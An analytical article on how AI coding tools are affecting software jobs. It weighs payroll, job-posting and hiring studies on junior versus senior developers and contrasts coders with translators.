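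Even a correct estimate of the shortfall might misrepresent AI's overall effect on coding employment. Cash machines took over much of bank tellers' work, and Crane and Soto's method shows teller employment falling far behind that of other bank staff after 1980. But the number of tellers stayed roughly flat, partly because cheaper branches encouraged banks to open more. The method measures displacement within each industry, but not any industry growth caused by the same technology.

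Crane and Soto found no break in coders' average wages in 2022, but they caution that a change in who has the jobs could hide a break. Advertised pay gives a partial check because it doesn't depend on who already works at a company. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site Indeed, described growth in advertised software pay as volatile but trending upward to December 2025. So there is no obvious sign yet that salaried coders have had a pay cut like the one that came with post-editing in translation.

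### Programmers and software developers

American statistics separate computer programmers, who mainly write code to someone else's specification, from software developers, who also design the system. This roughly matches the split between routine and senior work that the pattern depends on. The number of programmers has been falling since the early 2000s, long before AI could write useful code, while the number of developers has grown rapidly. According to Crane and Soto, developers made up 1.37 per cent of American workers by 2022, and programmers 0.29 per cent.

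Some of this shift probably reflects changes in job titles rather than routine work disappearing while design work survives. If a company starts calling its programmers "software engineers", statisticians may move them from the shrinking occupation to the growing one even though their work hasn't changed. Statisticians are supposed to classify people by their duties, but the duties of the two occupations overlap a great deal. Crane and Soto trained a model to sort people's descriptions of their own work, and it classified 73 per cent of programmers' descriptions and 28 per cent of developers' as programming. The second figure is probably too low because they treated vague phrases such as "develop software" as something other than programming. The sample included only 22 programmers, so neither percentage is precise.

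Since ChatGPT, employment growth seems to have slowed less for software developers than for other coders. When Crane and Soto removed developers from the coder group, the slowdown grew from 3.2 to 4.2 points a year. The narrow group, which consisted mostly of developers, had a slowdown of only 1.2 points. Much of the 3.2-point slowdown comes from other occupations, including a large category that combines web developers with computer scientists.

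Web development includes a lot of routine commercial work, and its share of posts on Upwork has been falling, but the category covers too many kinds of work to show that simple websites account for the decline. The shortfall comes partly from scientists and mathematicians, whom few people have in mind when they talk about AI replacing programmers.

### Contract IT, the closest thing to a translation agency

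About a third of American coders work in an industry called computer systems design and related services. Most of its companies write, install or maintain software for other businesses. A client sends a specification and pays for the result, much as it would with a translation agency, so the loss of routine commercial work should appear here first. The table gives average yearly employment growth from payroll data that Crane and Soto compiled.

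| Industry | Before the pandemic | February 2020 to October 2022 | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer systems design (contract IT) | 3.25% | 3.87% | −1.25% |
| Software publishers | 8.79% | 10.42% | 0.05% |
| All private employers | 1.62% | 0.67% | 0.83% |

Contract IT firms have been losing jobs, while employment at companies that publish their own software has been roughly flat, which fits the pattern. But software publishers had been growing much faster than contract firms, so their growth fell by far more, and the end of the pandemic boom could explain a good part of both changes.

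Crane and Soto's method can miss coding jobs lost when companies use AI to do work they used to contract out. Suppose a retailer uses AI to build a stock-control system that it would previously have ordered from a contractor. The contractor loses the order and cuts its coders, testers and office staff by the same percentage. Coders' share of the contractor's workforce doesn't change, so the method counts the whole loss as an industry slump rather than a shift away from coders. If clients are cancelling contracts because of AI, the true effect on coders could be larger than 3 points a year. Leaving contract IT out of the analysis didn't change the results much, but that only shows that the measured shortfall also exists elsewhere.

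India does a lot of contract IT work for foreign clients, and its technology hiring has weakened while the rest of its job market looks healthy. In July 2026, Indian job postings on Indeed were 8.3 per cent higher than a year earlier, but postings for IT infrastructure, operations and support fell by 24 per cent, according to IANS's *India's job postings rebound in July, ending three-month slide* (2026). These jobs mostly involve keeping systems running and helping users, so the fall is better evidence about outsourced IT in general than about programming. Postings also don't measure how many people the big outsourcing companies already employ.

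### Job postings have recovered, but hiring hasn't

Crane and Soto's data stop in early 2026, when coding agents had been widely available for less than a year. More recent evidence comes mainly from job postings and looks encouraging at first. Indeed Hiring Lab found that American postings for software developers rose by almost 15 per cent between the launch of Claude Code in late February 2025 and June 2026, while postings for all jobs fell by 7 per cent. Software's share of postings also rose in most of the large economies it examined, but not in Germany or France.

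Software postings were still 27.5 per cent below their pre-pandemic level, however, while postings overall had returned to theirs. The size of the recovery also depends on the starting date. The same index, published in FRED's *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in the United States* (February 2020 = 100), rose only 9 per cent between 7 February 2025 and 1 May 2026, from 66.0 to 72.1. Postings were still falling in February 2025, so counting from Claude Code's launch a couple of weeks later gives a larger rise.

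Between May 2022 and May 2026, job postings generally fell most in the occupations most exposed to AI, but in the last year those occupations also recovered most. Hiring Lab suggests that AI may have moved from destroying jobs to creating them, which would be a clear example of the productivity effect. That could be right, but the fall began before ChatGPT, and postings often recover more after a large fall. If low interest rates and pandemic spending had inflated hiring in exposed occupations, postings there could have collapsed and then partly recovered regardless of AI.

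The new jobs also differ from the old ones. Hiring Lab attributes 71 per cent of the latest rise in software postings to senior roles, and 37 per cent to jobs with AI in the title. Fortune reports that more than 47 per cent of software postings on Indeed mentioned AI in April 2026. Some of those employers want people to build AI products, but others may only want developers who can use a coding assistant, which is now an ordinary requirement.

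Vacancies at technology companies have levelled off. *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026), which covers more than 9,000 technology companies worldwide, found that engineering vacancies grew by 29 per cent in 2024, 15 per cent in 2025 and only 2.5 per cent in the year to November 2026. There were fewer engineering vacancies in November than in March. These figures could differ from Indeed's because they are more recent or because they cover different employers. Indeed also includes banks, hospitals and manufacturers, which may be hiring developers to do work that AI has made affordable.

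Hiring looks much worse than either set of vacancies. American companies hired about 113,000 software engineers in the year to April 2026, less than half the 239,000 hired at the peak in 2022. Since January 2024, engineering vacancies have risen by 44 per cent while hires have fallen by 17 per cent. Rachitsky concludes that good engineers have become harder to find. Companies may instead be advertising jobs they are in no hurry to fill, or waiting for candidates with experience with AI tools, which few people have had time to gain.

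Fewer hires needn't mean fewer engineers, because people also leave their jobs less often when the market is weak. A company with 100 engineers that loses 20 and hires 24 in a year ends up with 104. If only 8 leave and it hires 11, hiring has fallen by more than half but the team still grows to 103. This kind of slowdown mainly hurts people looking for work. In mid-2025, Indeed Hiring Lab described American technology work in similar terms, saying that a hiring freeze in its third year had hurt job seekers more than employment.

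Product managers, who decide what a software team should build, are doing better than engineers. Rachitsky found that their share of hires across five core technology roles rose from 16 per cent in 2021 to 21 per cent in 2026. Designers' vacancies were at a record low. The growth in product managers' share could mean that the bottleneck has shifted from writing code to deciding what to build because of AI. It could also mean that some product managers now do work that companies used to give engineers and designers, in which case part of the fall in engineering hires is due to a change of job title.

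### What the official figures show in late 2026

Journalists most often measure American technology jobs by employment in the information sector. The sector had 2.74 million jobs in November 2026, down 109,000 in a year and back to its 2015 level, according to Wolf Street's *Where Are the Jobs?* (2026). It lost 23,000 jobs in August alone, and Human Resources Director's *Tech's jobs recession isn't over, and August's data proves it* (2026) presents that loss as proof that the technology slump continues.

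The sector's job numbers are a poor guide to coders' employment. The sector includes film studios, broadcasters, publishers and telephone companies, but leaves out contract IT firms, which belong to professional and business services. Crane and Soto's figures put only about 1 per cent of coders in software publishing and 33 per cent in contract IT. Professional and business services gained 197,000 jobs over the same year, but that sector also includes everything from law firms to waste management, so the gain doesn't show much about coders either. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) reported little change in either sector in November.

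Counts of technology occupations come closer to measuring software employment, but they are still too broad. Monthly estimates from CompTIA, a company that sells technology training and certifications, include support staff as well as coders. CompTIA's *Technology workforce grows outside the tech sector* (2026) describes technology employment as "on solid footing" at the start of December, with much of the growth at employers outside the tech industry. Crane and Soto also found coders doing best at those employers.

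The monthly estimates can be confusing, however. In CompTIA's July figures, technology companies gained about 3,700 jobs while technology occupations across the economy lost about 26,000. Unemployment in technology occupations was 2.8 per cent that month, compared with 4.3 per cent for all workers. But an occupation's unemployment rate generally counts people by their last job, so it leaves out graduates who have never worked as programmers and programmers who gave up and became teachers.

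None of these sources shows a collapse in the number of coders by the end of 2026. They also don't include an update to Crane and Soto's comparison, so they can't show whether the shortfall grew once coding agents became common.

### Layoffs blamed on AI

Layoff announcements have shaped the public debate much more than any of these statistics. People have blamed AI for recent layoffs at companies including the payments firm Block, Snapchat's owner Snap and the accounting software maker Intuit. But New York State asks companies that report large layoffs to tick a box if AI or automation played a part, and almost none have.

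Companies have good reasons to exaggerate AI's role in layoffs when they talk to investors. Saying that AI has made the company more efficient sounds better than admitting that it hired too many people in 2021. Many software companies also sell AI products, and claiming to need fewer people advertises them. Some companies cut jobs to help pay for AI. Those layoffs are a result of AI in one sense, but they don't show that it can do the work of the people who left.

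On an official form, by contrast, companies have an incentive not to mention AI. Ticking the box could bring bad publicity, angry employees and attention from politicians, and a company gains nothing by it. Honest managers may also find the question hard to answer. If a company reorganises a department, buys AI software and loses a big customer in the same quarter, "restructuring" is an accurate description that avoids mentioning AI. So both the empty boxes and the announcements are weak evidence of how large a part AI plays.

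A company's actions over the following year would be better evidence. If it keeps releasing software at the same pace without hiring replacements, expanding overseas or paying contractors, AI may have replaced some of its coders. If it soon advertises similar jobs, that explanation was probably wrong. The announcements would still be hard to interpret because they usually cover the whole company, including sales and customer support.

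Layoffs may be a poor measure of AI's effect on employment. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research showing that AI affects employment through slower hiring rather than more dismissals. Firing people requires severance pay, damages morale, and removes employees who know how the company's systems work, which is knowledge the company needs to use AI well. It is cheaper to leave jobs unfilled when people quit. If a tenth of a company's coders leave each year and it replaces none of them, it will have 27 per cent fewer after three years without any layoffs.

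Employers might even do this before AI has made anyone more productive. Crane and Soto note that because hiring and firing are expensive, a company that expects to need fewer coders soon may stop hiring now. In that case, some of the shortfall since 2022 reflects employers' forecasts about AI, and they could reverse it if those forecasts turn out wrong.

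## Are junior developers shut out while senior developers keep their jobs?

When a company shrinks by leaving jobs unfilled, its current employees keep their jobs, while people who hoped to join it, many of them young, miss out. American data show roughly this pattern in occupations with high exposure to AI, including software development, where employers have hired fewer beginners since late 2022 and experienced workers have mostly kept their jobs. But juniors aren't shut out altogether, and it is much less certain how far AI is responsible.

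### What the payroll records show

The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which uses records up to September 2025 from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million American workers. The paper found a 16 per cent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, while employment of experienced workers remained stable.

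"Relative" means compared with workers of the same age in less exposed occupations. The estimate also controls for firm-level shocks, which are events that affect a whole company. Suppose a company loses a big customer and then employs 25 per cent fewer young programmers and 10 per cent fewer young warehouse workers. The method attributes a 10 per cent fall to the company's general trouble and counts only the extra fall among programmers, which is about 17 per cent (75 is 17 per cent less than 90).

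In an August 2026 revision with data to June, Brynjolfsson and colleagues switched to a simpler measure without this control. For every 100 young workers in November 2022, the most exposed two-fifths of occupations had 89 by June 2026, and the other occupations had 110. Since 89 is 19 per cent less than 110, they report that young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others. It fell by 11 per cent, and the rest of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations.

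The headline figures from successive versions (13, 16 and 19 per cent) therefore aren't directly comparable. By the simpler measure, the gap grew from 15 per cent in July 2025 to 19 per cent in June 2026. The 19 per cent is easy to confuse with a separate figure in the first version, a fall of nearly 20 per cent in employment among software developers aged 22 to 25. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured that fall from a peak in late 2022, without a comparison group, so it includes any effect of the end of the pandemic hiring boom.

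The gap comes from less hiring. Young workers in exposed jobs left or lost their jobs less often than before, and the drop was at least as large as among young workers in the least exposed jobs.

A hiring slowdown affects the youngest age group most even if employers have nothing against juniors. A company might have 40 developers aged 22 to 25, ten of each age, and hire ten 22-year-olds a year as ten others turn 26. If it halves its intake for two years, the group shrinks by a quarter, to 30, without the company dismissing anyone. Its older group keeps growing as people move into it. Comparing young workers in different occupations removes some of this effect but not all, because people tend to enter exposed jobs after university, while many start less exposed jobs at 18. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, which suggests that this effect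 isn't the whole explanation.

### How much of the gap is due to AI?

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, finds the early timing somewhat surprising because AI models could do very little in 2022. It lists interest rates, pandemic overhiring and remote work as other possible causes.

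The gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked, which weakens the interest-rate explanation. Controlling for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates also barely changes the result. But that measure dates from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it could easily miss the effect of higher rates on software start-ups that relied on cheap money from investors.

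Overhiring explains part of the fall. Early in the pandemic, employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed. It has since fallen by about 30 points, leaving it about 17 points below where it was before the boom. The early gain had already disappeared by November 2022, so a simple correction should have ended then.

Remote work is harder to rule out as an explanation. Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job adverts, found that the link between AI exposure and weak junior hiring largely disappeared once they accounted for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis with ADP's records and found that AI exposure mattered and remote work didn't. Since the same method gave opposite results in the two datasets, neither result deserves much confidence.

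Controlling for education makes the largest difference. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates cuts the gap between the most and least exposed from 18 to 9 points. This could mean that something other than AI has hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But if AI is best at what people learn from textbooks, it would hurt graduates most, and controlling for education would remove part of AI's real effect.

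The revision also weakened the estimate that controls for firm-level shocks. Under the original rules for selecting firms, the estimated fall for the most exposed fifth of occupations roughly halved and was no longer statistically significant. That fifth includes computer programmers and many software developers. The estimate for the next fifth held up.

ADP's clients also differ from American employers as a whole. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers in the most exposed occupations fell behind by 13 points in ADP's records but by only 2 points in a large census survey. But in professional services, information and finance, the gap was similar in both sources, at 23 and 21 points. Many coders work in these industries, so the finding is probably more reliable for them than for the whole workforce.

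The best evidence that AI plays a part is that young workers lost ground in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to Anthropic's model Claude, but not in those where people mostly use it to learn or to improve their own work. Interest rates wouldn't obviously produce that difference. Even so, in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues write that they can't yet say definitively whether AI is the cause.

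### Junior hiring at firms that adopt AI

Exposure is measured by occupation, so it can't distinguish firms that use AI from those that don't. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, used nearly 200 million American job adverts to identify firms adopting generative AI. They first searched for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "prompt engineering", which appeared in about 603,000 adverts. Of these, a language model picked out about 132,000 from employers seeking someone to build generative AI into their own work. The study counted any firm with at least one such advert as an adopter.

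Hosseini and Lichtinger used LinkedIn profiles to track staff at 281,111 firms up to early 2025, and identified 10,433 of those firms as AI adopters. Junior employment at adopters followed the same path as at other firms until the end of 2022, then fell about 9 per cent behind within six quarters. Senior employment kept growing faster at adopters than at other firms, as it had since 2015.

Junior employment at these firms began to fall in early 2023, which is suspiciously early. This comparison counts firms as adopters throughout, but around 400 a month were still becoming adopters in 2024, so most had not yet advertised for an AI specialist when the fall began. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over soon, the same explanation Crane and Soto raised for coders.

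A second analysis avoids this problem by measuring time from each firm's first advert for an AI specialist. It found that junior employment did not change unusually in the two years before the advert but fell by 8 per cent in the two years after it. This is better evidence that adopting AI affects junior employment, though the advert might be part of a wider reorganisation that would have reduced junior hiring anyway.

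The decline here also comes from less hiring. After 2022, junior hires per quarter at adopters fell by about four relative to other firms, while junior departures fell by about one. Hosseini and Lichtinger describe the drop in hiring as about 80 per cent, which is probably far too high. They divide it by five junior hires per quarter, which seems to be the average across all firms, but adopters are about five times as large as other firms. Their descriptive figures imply that a typical adopter hires around 15 juniors per quarter, so the drop is closer to 25 per cent, which also fits the 9 per cent fall in junior employment much better.

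### Why hire fewer juniors if AI helps them most?

In experiments, AI tools raised the productivity of software developers, especially less experienced ones. Hosseini and Lichtinger's model explains why these gains might not make juniors more attractive to employers.

Suppose the juniors on a team work a total of 1,000 hours a month. AI takes over 300 of those hours and makes juniors 25 per cent faster at the rest, so the remaining 700 hours take 560. Juniors also become good enough to take on 60 hours of work that seniors used to do. The team now needs 620 hours of junior time, down from 1,000, even though every junior is more productive.

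The job adverts support only part of this account. After ChatGPT's release, employers that adopted AI listed fewer of the tasks it does well in adverts for juniors but not in those for seniors, though the statistical evidence is modest. There was no sign of senior tasks moving into junior adverts, so the adverts don't yet support the hope that beginners will skip routine work and start on more interesting problems.

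The model also assumes that the firm produces no more than before, which leaves out the productivity effect. A firm that grows quickly enough could need more juniors even if each project needs fewer.

### Heavy AI spenders hired more juniors

*A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) links payments made through Ramp, a corporate card and bill-payment company, to staff records from the workforce data company Revelio Labs. It counts a firm as an adopter once the firm has spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row. Among the third of adopters that spent most per employee, total staff rose by 10.2 per cent and entry-level staff by 12 per cent over the first two years, compared with firms that adopted later. Other adopters showed no clear change.

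Ramp's *Companies hire more after AI adoption* puts "heavy" AI spending at about $30 per employee per month at first, which is a modest threshold. It also reports that the heavy spenders hired engineers faster after adopting AI.

The obvious objection is that successful firms both buy AI and hire people. Kharazian and colleagues found that adopters were already larger and growing faster before they adopted. Comparing early adopters with later ones helps, since the later ones are presumably similar companies, but it doesn't rule out events that lead a firm to buy AI and hire at around the same time. A start-up that raises $20 million in March may buy AI tools in April and spend the next year hiring people it would have hired without the tools.

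The definition of heavy spending may add to the problem, because it divides a firm's AI spending after adoption by its staff numbers before adoption. If a firm with 20 employees spends $30 a month per person and quickly grows to 30 people, its bill rises to $900, which counts as $45 for each of the original 20 employees. Fast growth can therefore make a firm look like a heavy user. This can't explain the whole result, because the extra growth appeared only after six to twelve months, but it is a reason to doubt that AI caused all of the extra growth.

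Hosseini and Lichtinger also used Revelio Labs' data, with the same definition of juniors, so the disagreement doesn't come from how the two studies classify workers. It may arise because they cover different kinds of firms. Many of Ramp's heaviest AI users have venture capital backing, while Hosseini and Lichtinger's adopters have about 550 employees on average. Large companies may be cutting back on juniors while start-ups take some of them on. ADP's records would miss much of the hiring by start-ups because they include few very small firms.

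The July edition of Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) reports the same divide. Employment is growing more slowly in the occupations most exposed to AI, but employers that have adopted AI do not show that pattern. Both findings can be true if these employers are growing at their competitors' expense, or if they would have grown anyway.

### Denmark and Sweden

Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed Danish workers about their use of AI and linked the answers to employment records. Adoption was rapid, but they found no effect on earnings or hours. This is strong evidence against large losses among people who already had jobs. It is weaker evidence about beginners, because a survey of workers can't include graduates who were never hired.

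In a Swedish study, Lodefalk and colleagues compared occupations within the same employers and found that, since ChatGPT's release, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by about 5.5 per cent in highly exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones. Employment of workers over 50 rose slightly.

| Study | Compared with | Younger or junior workers | Older or senior workers |
|---|---|---|---|
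| Brynjolfsson and colleagues (US, to June 2026) | Less exposed occupations | −19% | No comparable gap |
| Hosseini and Lichtinger (US, to early 2025) | Firms that hadn't adopted AI | −9% | Continued earlier growth |
| Kharazian and colleagues (US, to February 2026) | Firms that adopted AI later | +12% at heavy spenders | Not directly comparable |
| Lodefalk and colleagues (Sweden) | Less exposed occupations, same employer | −5.5% | Slight rise over age 50 |
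| Humlum and Vestergaard (Denmark) | Workers who adopted AI less | No separate result for juniors | No effect on pay or hours overall |

None of these figures is an estimate for software developers alone. Brynjolfsson and colleagues get almost the same result when they leave out computer occupations. A slump confined to the technology industry is therefore a poor explanation for the gap, but the gap also doesn't show how much AI has hurt coders in particular.

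Job adverts come closer to measuring demand for junior developers, and they show a similar pattern. Indeed Hiring Lab found that senior roles account for most of the recent recovery in American software postings. An earlier analysis by Lisa Simon of Revelio Labs, who also worked on the Ramp study, found that entry-level postings across all occupations fell by more than 35 per cent after January 2023, most steeply in highly exposed roles. That is compatible with the Ramp study's finding, since most employers aren't heavy AI spenders.

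### Have senior developers kept their jobs and pay?

Experienced workers in exposed occupations have done about as well as experienced workers elsewhere. At the firms in ADP's sample, employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations grew by about 10 per cent between November 2022 and June 2026. Experienced translators did worse, and many left the profession.

Some of this research defines "senior" broadly. Hosseini and Lichtinger count everyone above the two lowest of seven levels as senior, so a developer a few years into a career could qualify. Their results suggest that being past the junior levels protects people, but they don't show that only top experts are safe.

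Some experienced workers have probably lost jobs too. Fortune's *AI is changing work faster than the data can keep up* (2026) describes a California Policy Lab study of unemployment benefit claims, which found no statewide surge from highly exposed occupations such as software development. But claims were elevated among college-educated workers in those occupations, and they rose significantly in the San Francisco area. These figures can't settle what happened to beginners, since people who have never had a job generally can't claim.

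There is little sign that senior developers' pay is rising faster than other workers'. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found only small differences in base pay between more and less exposed occupations. Among people who stayed with the same employer, real pay grew more slowly in exposed jobs at all ages. Older new hires did slightly better in exposed jobs, as one would expect if companies were competing for experienced people.

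After ChatGPT's release, pay rose somewhat faster for the youngest software developers than for older ones, though the difference has since narrowed. That could just mean that companies stopped hiring their lowest-paid juniors. The data also leave out bonuses and shares, which can be a large part of a senior developer's income at a big technology company, so they could miss a boom in pay at the very top.

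### Who will be senior in ten years?

Junior developers have traditionally learned by fixing small bugs and writing simple functions under supervision, which also gave the company useful work. In Garicano and Rayo's theory of apprenticeship, juniors do this routine work in exchange for training. If AI does the work almost for free, juniors have less to offer in return.

Suppose a junior developer costs a company $90,000 a year, including the time seniors spend helping her, and produces work worth $70,000 in each of her first two years. The company loses $40,000 over those two years. If her work is worth $20,000 a year more than she costs over the next three years, the company gains $60,000 and comes out $20,000 ahead. Now suppose AI reduces the value of her work in the first two years to $50,000 a year. The company would lose $80,000 in that time and end up $20,000 behind after five years,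 so it doesn't hire her, even though she would have become a good developer.

A competitor can hire a junior developer away at the end of her second year and benefit from training it didn't pay for. Each company would therefore prefer that others train juniors, and the industry could run short of senior developers even if every employer saw the shortage coming.

AI might also make training cheaper. If it helped the junior in this example become profitable after one year instead of two, the company would lose only $40,000 before then and would again have a reason to hire her. The experiments in which novices gain most from AI are encouraging, but they measure how much people produce with the tool rather than how much they learn. A junior who finishes twice as many tasks with AI may not learn twice as much, and she may learn less if she never has to work out why the code failed.

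Brynjolfsson and colleagues distinguish codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and documentation, from tacit knowledge, which they gain through practice. Employment of young workers has grown more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge, while experienced workers have done better in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge. After controlling for education, only the result for experienced workers remains statistically significant. If AI mainly replaces codified knowledge, beginners need tacit knowledge sooner but have fewer jobs in which to gain it.

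A shortage of seniors would probably develop slowly. In a hypothetical industry with 1,000 senior developers, 40 retire each year and 40 people who joined ten years earlier replace them. If companies cut junior hiring by a quarter from 2023 to 2027, the industry would gain 30 new seniors a year instead of 40 from 2033 to 2037. By the end of 2037 it would have 950, a shortage of 5 per cent. Employers might hardly notice this if AI had reduced the number of seniors they needed, but a longer or deeper cut would matter much more. Companies also couldn't fix a shortage quickly, because a developer with ten years' experience in 2033 would have to have started in 2023.

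Hosseini and Lichtinger found that firms that adopted AI promoted juniors slightly more often after 2022, but the increase was tiny compared with the fall in hiring.

Students' choices could make a shortage worse. If bad news about junior jobs puts students off computer science, companies that want to resume hiring beginners in a few years will have fewer to choose from. Falling enrolment can explain little of the decline in young developers' employment so far, because most Americans who chose a four-year computer science degree after ChatGPT came out won't graduate until 2027 or later.

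## Why has software differed from translation, and will the difference last?

Senior developers have mostly kept their jobs as AI writes more of their code, but many experienced translators are leaving or refusing the work that remains. In the Financial Times, O'Connor and Burn-Murdoch attribute the difference to which part of each job AI took over. In Autor and Thompson's terms, it took developers' easy tasks and translators' hard ones. Developers have more time to solve problems because AI took over the typing, which Burn-Murdoch considers routine and laborious. Translators are left with more routine work because AI took over the creative part of their job, working out how to convey a meaning in another language.

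This contrast is probably too simple. Mark Rawson told O'Connor that thorough checking is harder than translating, so the hard part of translation remains. Developers also use coding agents for much more than writing code. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions in which developers used coding agents on public projects. The most common specific request was to explain existing code or behaviour (18 per cent of prompts), ahead of writing new code (12 per cent). Understanding a program is part of solving problems with it, and developers now hand some of that work to AI too.

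In both software and translation, a machine now writes a draft and a person checks it, but the working terms are very different. A salaried developer asks an AI agent for code, decides what to keep and earns the same salary as before, while a freelance post-editor receives the draft from an agency that has already cut the fee. Some of the apparent difference between software and translation may therefore come from comparing employees with freelancers.

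### Routine software work resembles translation

If the way work is organised matters this much, software jobs organised like translation should fare similarly. The table compares typical examples of a translation job, a routine software job and the kind of system many senior developers look after.

| | Translating a product manual | Building a simple website | Running a company's payment system |
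|---|---|---|---|
| What the worker starts with | The complete original text | A short brief | Needs that are partly unknown and keep changing |
| How the client judges quality | Often can't read the result | Looks at it and clicks around | Tests, complaints and failures |
| Cost of a typical error | A confusing instruction | A broken contact form | Lost money or leaked data |
| Work after delivery | Little until the next edition | Occasional updates | Continuous |
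| Knowledge of the client's business | Mainly terminology | Some | Extensive |
| Who usually does it | Freelancers, often through agencies | Freelancers and small firms | Mostly employees |

The website is more like the manual than the payment system in most respects, and the evidence on routine software work does look more like the evidence on translation. Web development and small scripts have lost share on Upwork, and American contract IT firms have been losing jobs. In the comments on *Software Engineering Is Not Dead*, on the website of the contractor Atomic Object, Michael Marsiglia told a reader whose firm was under pressure that existing clients were getting the same results in fewer hours, which reduced revenue. A firm that charges by the hour loses revenue this way even if its rate doesn't fall.

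National spending figures weakly support the same conclusion. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, report that packaged products rose from 46.3 to 49.6 per cent of American software investment between 2022 and 2025, while software that firms build for themselves fell from 14.0 to 13.3 per cent. The remainder, custom software that outside firms write to order, therefore fell from 39.7 to 37.1 per cent. The change is small, and nothing in the figures connects it to AI. But if companies were dropping contractors for routine work, custom software's share should fall.

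Clients can judge software better than a translation they can't read, but they can still miss serious faults. A restaurant owner can see that a booking form works without knowing that it exposes customers' phone numbers. Baumann and colleagues ran an automatic security scanner on the code from the sessions they studied. Where the agent had written more than 99 per cent of the code, the scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 where people had written all of it. A client who chooses the cheapest developer because the website looks fine makes much the same mistake as one who accepts a fluent but wrong translation.

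Maintenance is a clearer difference, because software, unlike a manual, can fail when more people use it. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) describes a company that brought in about 241,000 lines of code first built with an AI agent. Many of the defects appeared only under real use and with real data. Five developers then made 1,019 sets of changes over four months, including new features as well as repairs. An AI tool is credited in at least 29 per cent of the changes, so agents were doing some of the maintenance too. The paper concludes that agents got stuck on database faults more because they lacked access than because they reasoned badly. A company willing to take the risk could remove that obstacle by giving them more access.

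### Deciding, executing and delivering

Narayanan and Kapoor offer the most developed argument that the difference will last. They divide software work into deciding what to build, executing the decision by designing and writing the code, and delivering a result that someone has tested and will answer for. They call this a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich" and argue that AI has compressed only execution. Deciding and delivering still require a deep understanding of the code and the business, which takes time to gain.

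Part of their evidence is that developers never spent most of their time writing code. A 2019 paper they cite summarised earlier studies that put coding at 9 to 61 per cent of working time. If AI made coding instantaneous and nothing else changed, a project would need 9 per cent less developer time at the bottom of that range and 61 per cent less at the top. A 9 per cent saving would hardly affect employment, but 61 per cent is more than most post-editors are said to save.

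Narayanan and Kapoor think most of this saving has already happened, so even a perfect coding agent would change little. But companies mostly shrink by leaving jobs unfilled, which takes years, so the effect of time saved in 2025 and 2026 on employment may not be visible yet.

They also expect the "decide" layer to stay as thick as ever. Once AI can make a certain kind of decision, every company can delegate it, so it no longer gives any of them an advantage, and people move on to harder decisions. This is plausible but hard to test, because once AI takes over a decision, anyone can reclassify it as execution. It also leaves open how many people will make the decisions. A company that used to have 20 engineers making small design choices might need only five to make the big ones.

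Translation has these layers too. Someone decides which texts to translate and for whom, and someone is responsible for the result. But the client or agency usually makes the first decision, and most of what the translation must say is already in the original text, so freelance translators mostly sold execution. The sandwich model explains why they were vulnerable, and it implies that developers who receive a finished specification are vulnerable for the same reason.

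### Far more code, slightly more software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) provide the best test of the argument in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. They then compared how much each produced at successive stages, including commits (saved sets of changes), pull requests (requests for colleagues to review changes and add them to the project) and releases (packaged versions for users).

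| Tool adopted | Lines of code | Commits | Pull requests | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | +228% | +36% | +11% | +10% |
| Agents that work alongside the developer | +741% | +109% | +65% | +20% |
| Agents that work on their own | +658% | +34% | +72% | Not measured |
| All three combined | 17.3 times | 2.8 times | 2.5 times | 1.3 times |

Narayanan and Kapoor pair an eightfold increase in code with a 30 per cent increase in releases, but those figures come from different rows. The eightfold increase went with 20 per cent more releases, and the 30 per cent increase went with 17 times as much code. Either correct pairing supports their argument more strongly than the one they quote.

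Demirer and colleagues conclude that human work at the later stages limits the gains from AI. From the autocomplete results, they estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. The elasticity measures how easily one can replace the other, and a value well below 1 means that developers need both in fairly fixed proportions. More code is therefore of little use without more people to review it, test it and decide what goes into the next version.

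Some of the gap may come from what the study counts. Agents tend to write longer code than people do, so 17 times as many lines isn't 17 times as much work. A project might also keep releasing once a month but put twice as many improvements into each release. The developers chose when to adopt the tools, and may have done so because they had a busy period ahead. Demirer and colleagues checked for this with Docker, a popular non-AI tool, and found that its adopters made 23 per cent more commits. That is far less than the 109 per cent for agents that work alongside a developer, but slightly more than those agents' effect on releases. The evidence that AI increases the amount of code is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it increases finished software, at least on public projects. The study provides little evidence about business software, which companies rarely develop in public.

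Developers also discard much of the code that agents write. In the first version of Baumann and colleagues' data, from April 2026, only 44 per cent of it ended up in a commit, which Narayanan and Kapoor cite as evidence that people remain in control. By September the share had risen to 59 per cent. Agents may have improved, but the sample also changed, growing from 205 projects to 707 and including a smaller proportion of Claude Code sessions. The developers are early adopters who agreed to publish their sessions, and the data do not include sessions in which the user abandoned everything.

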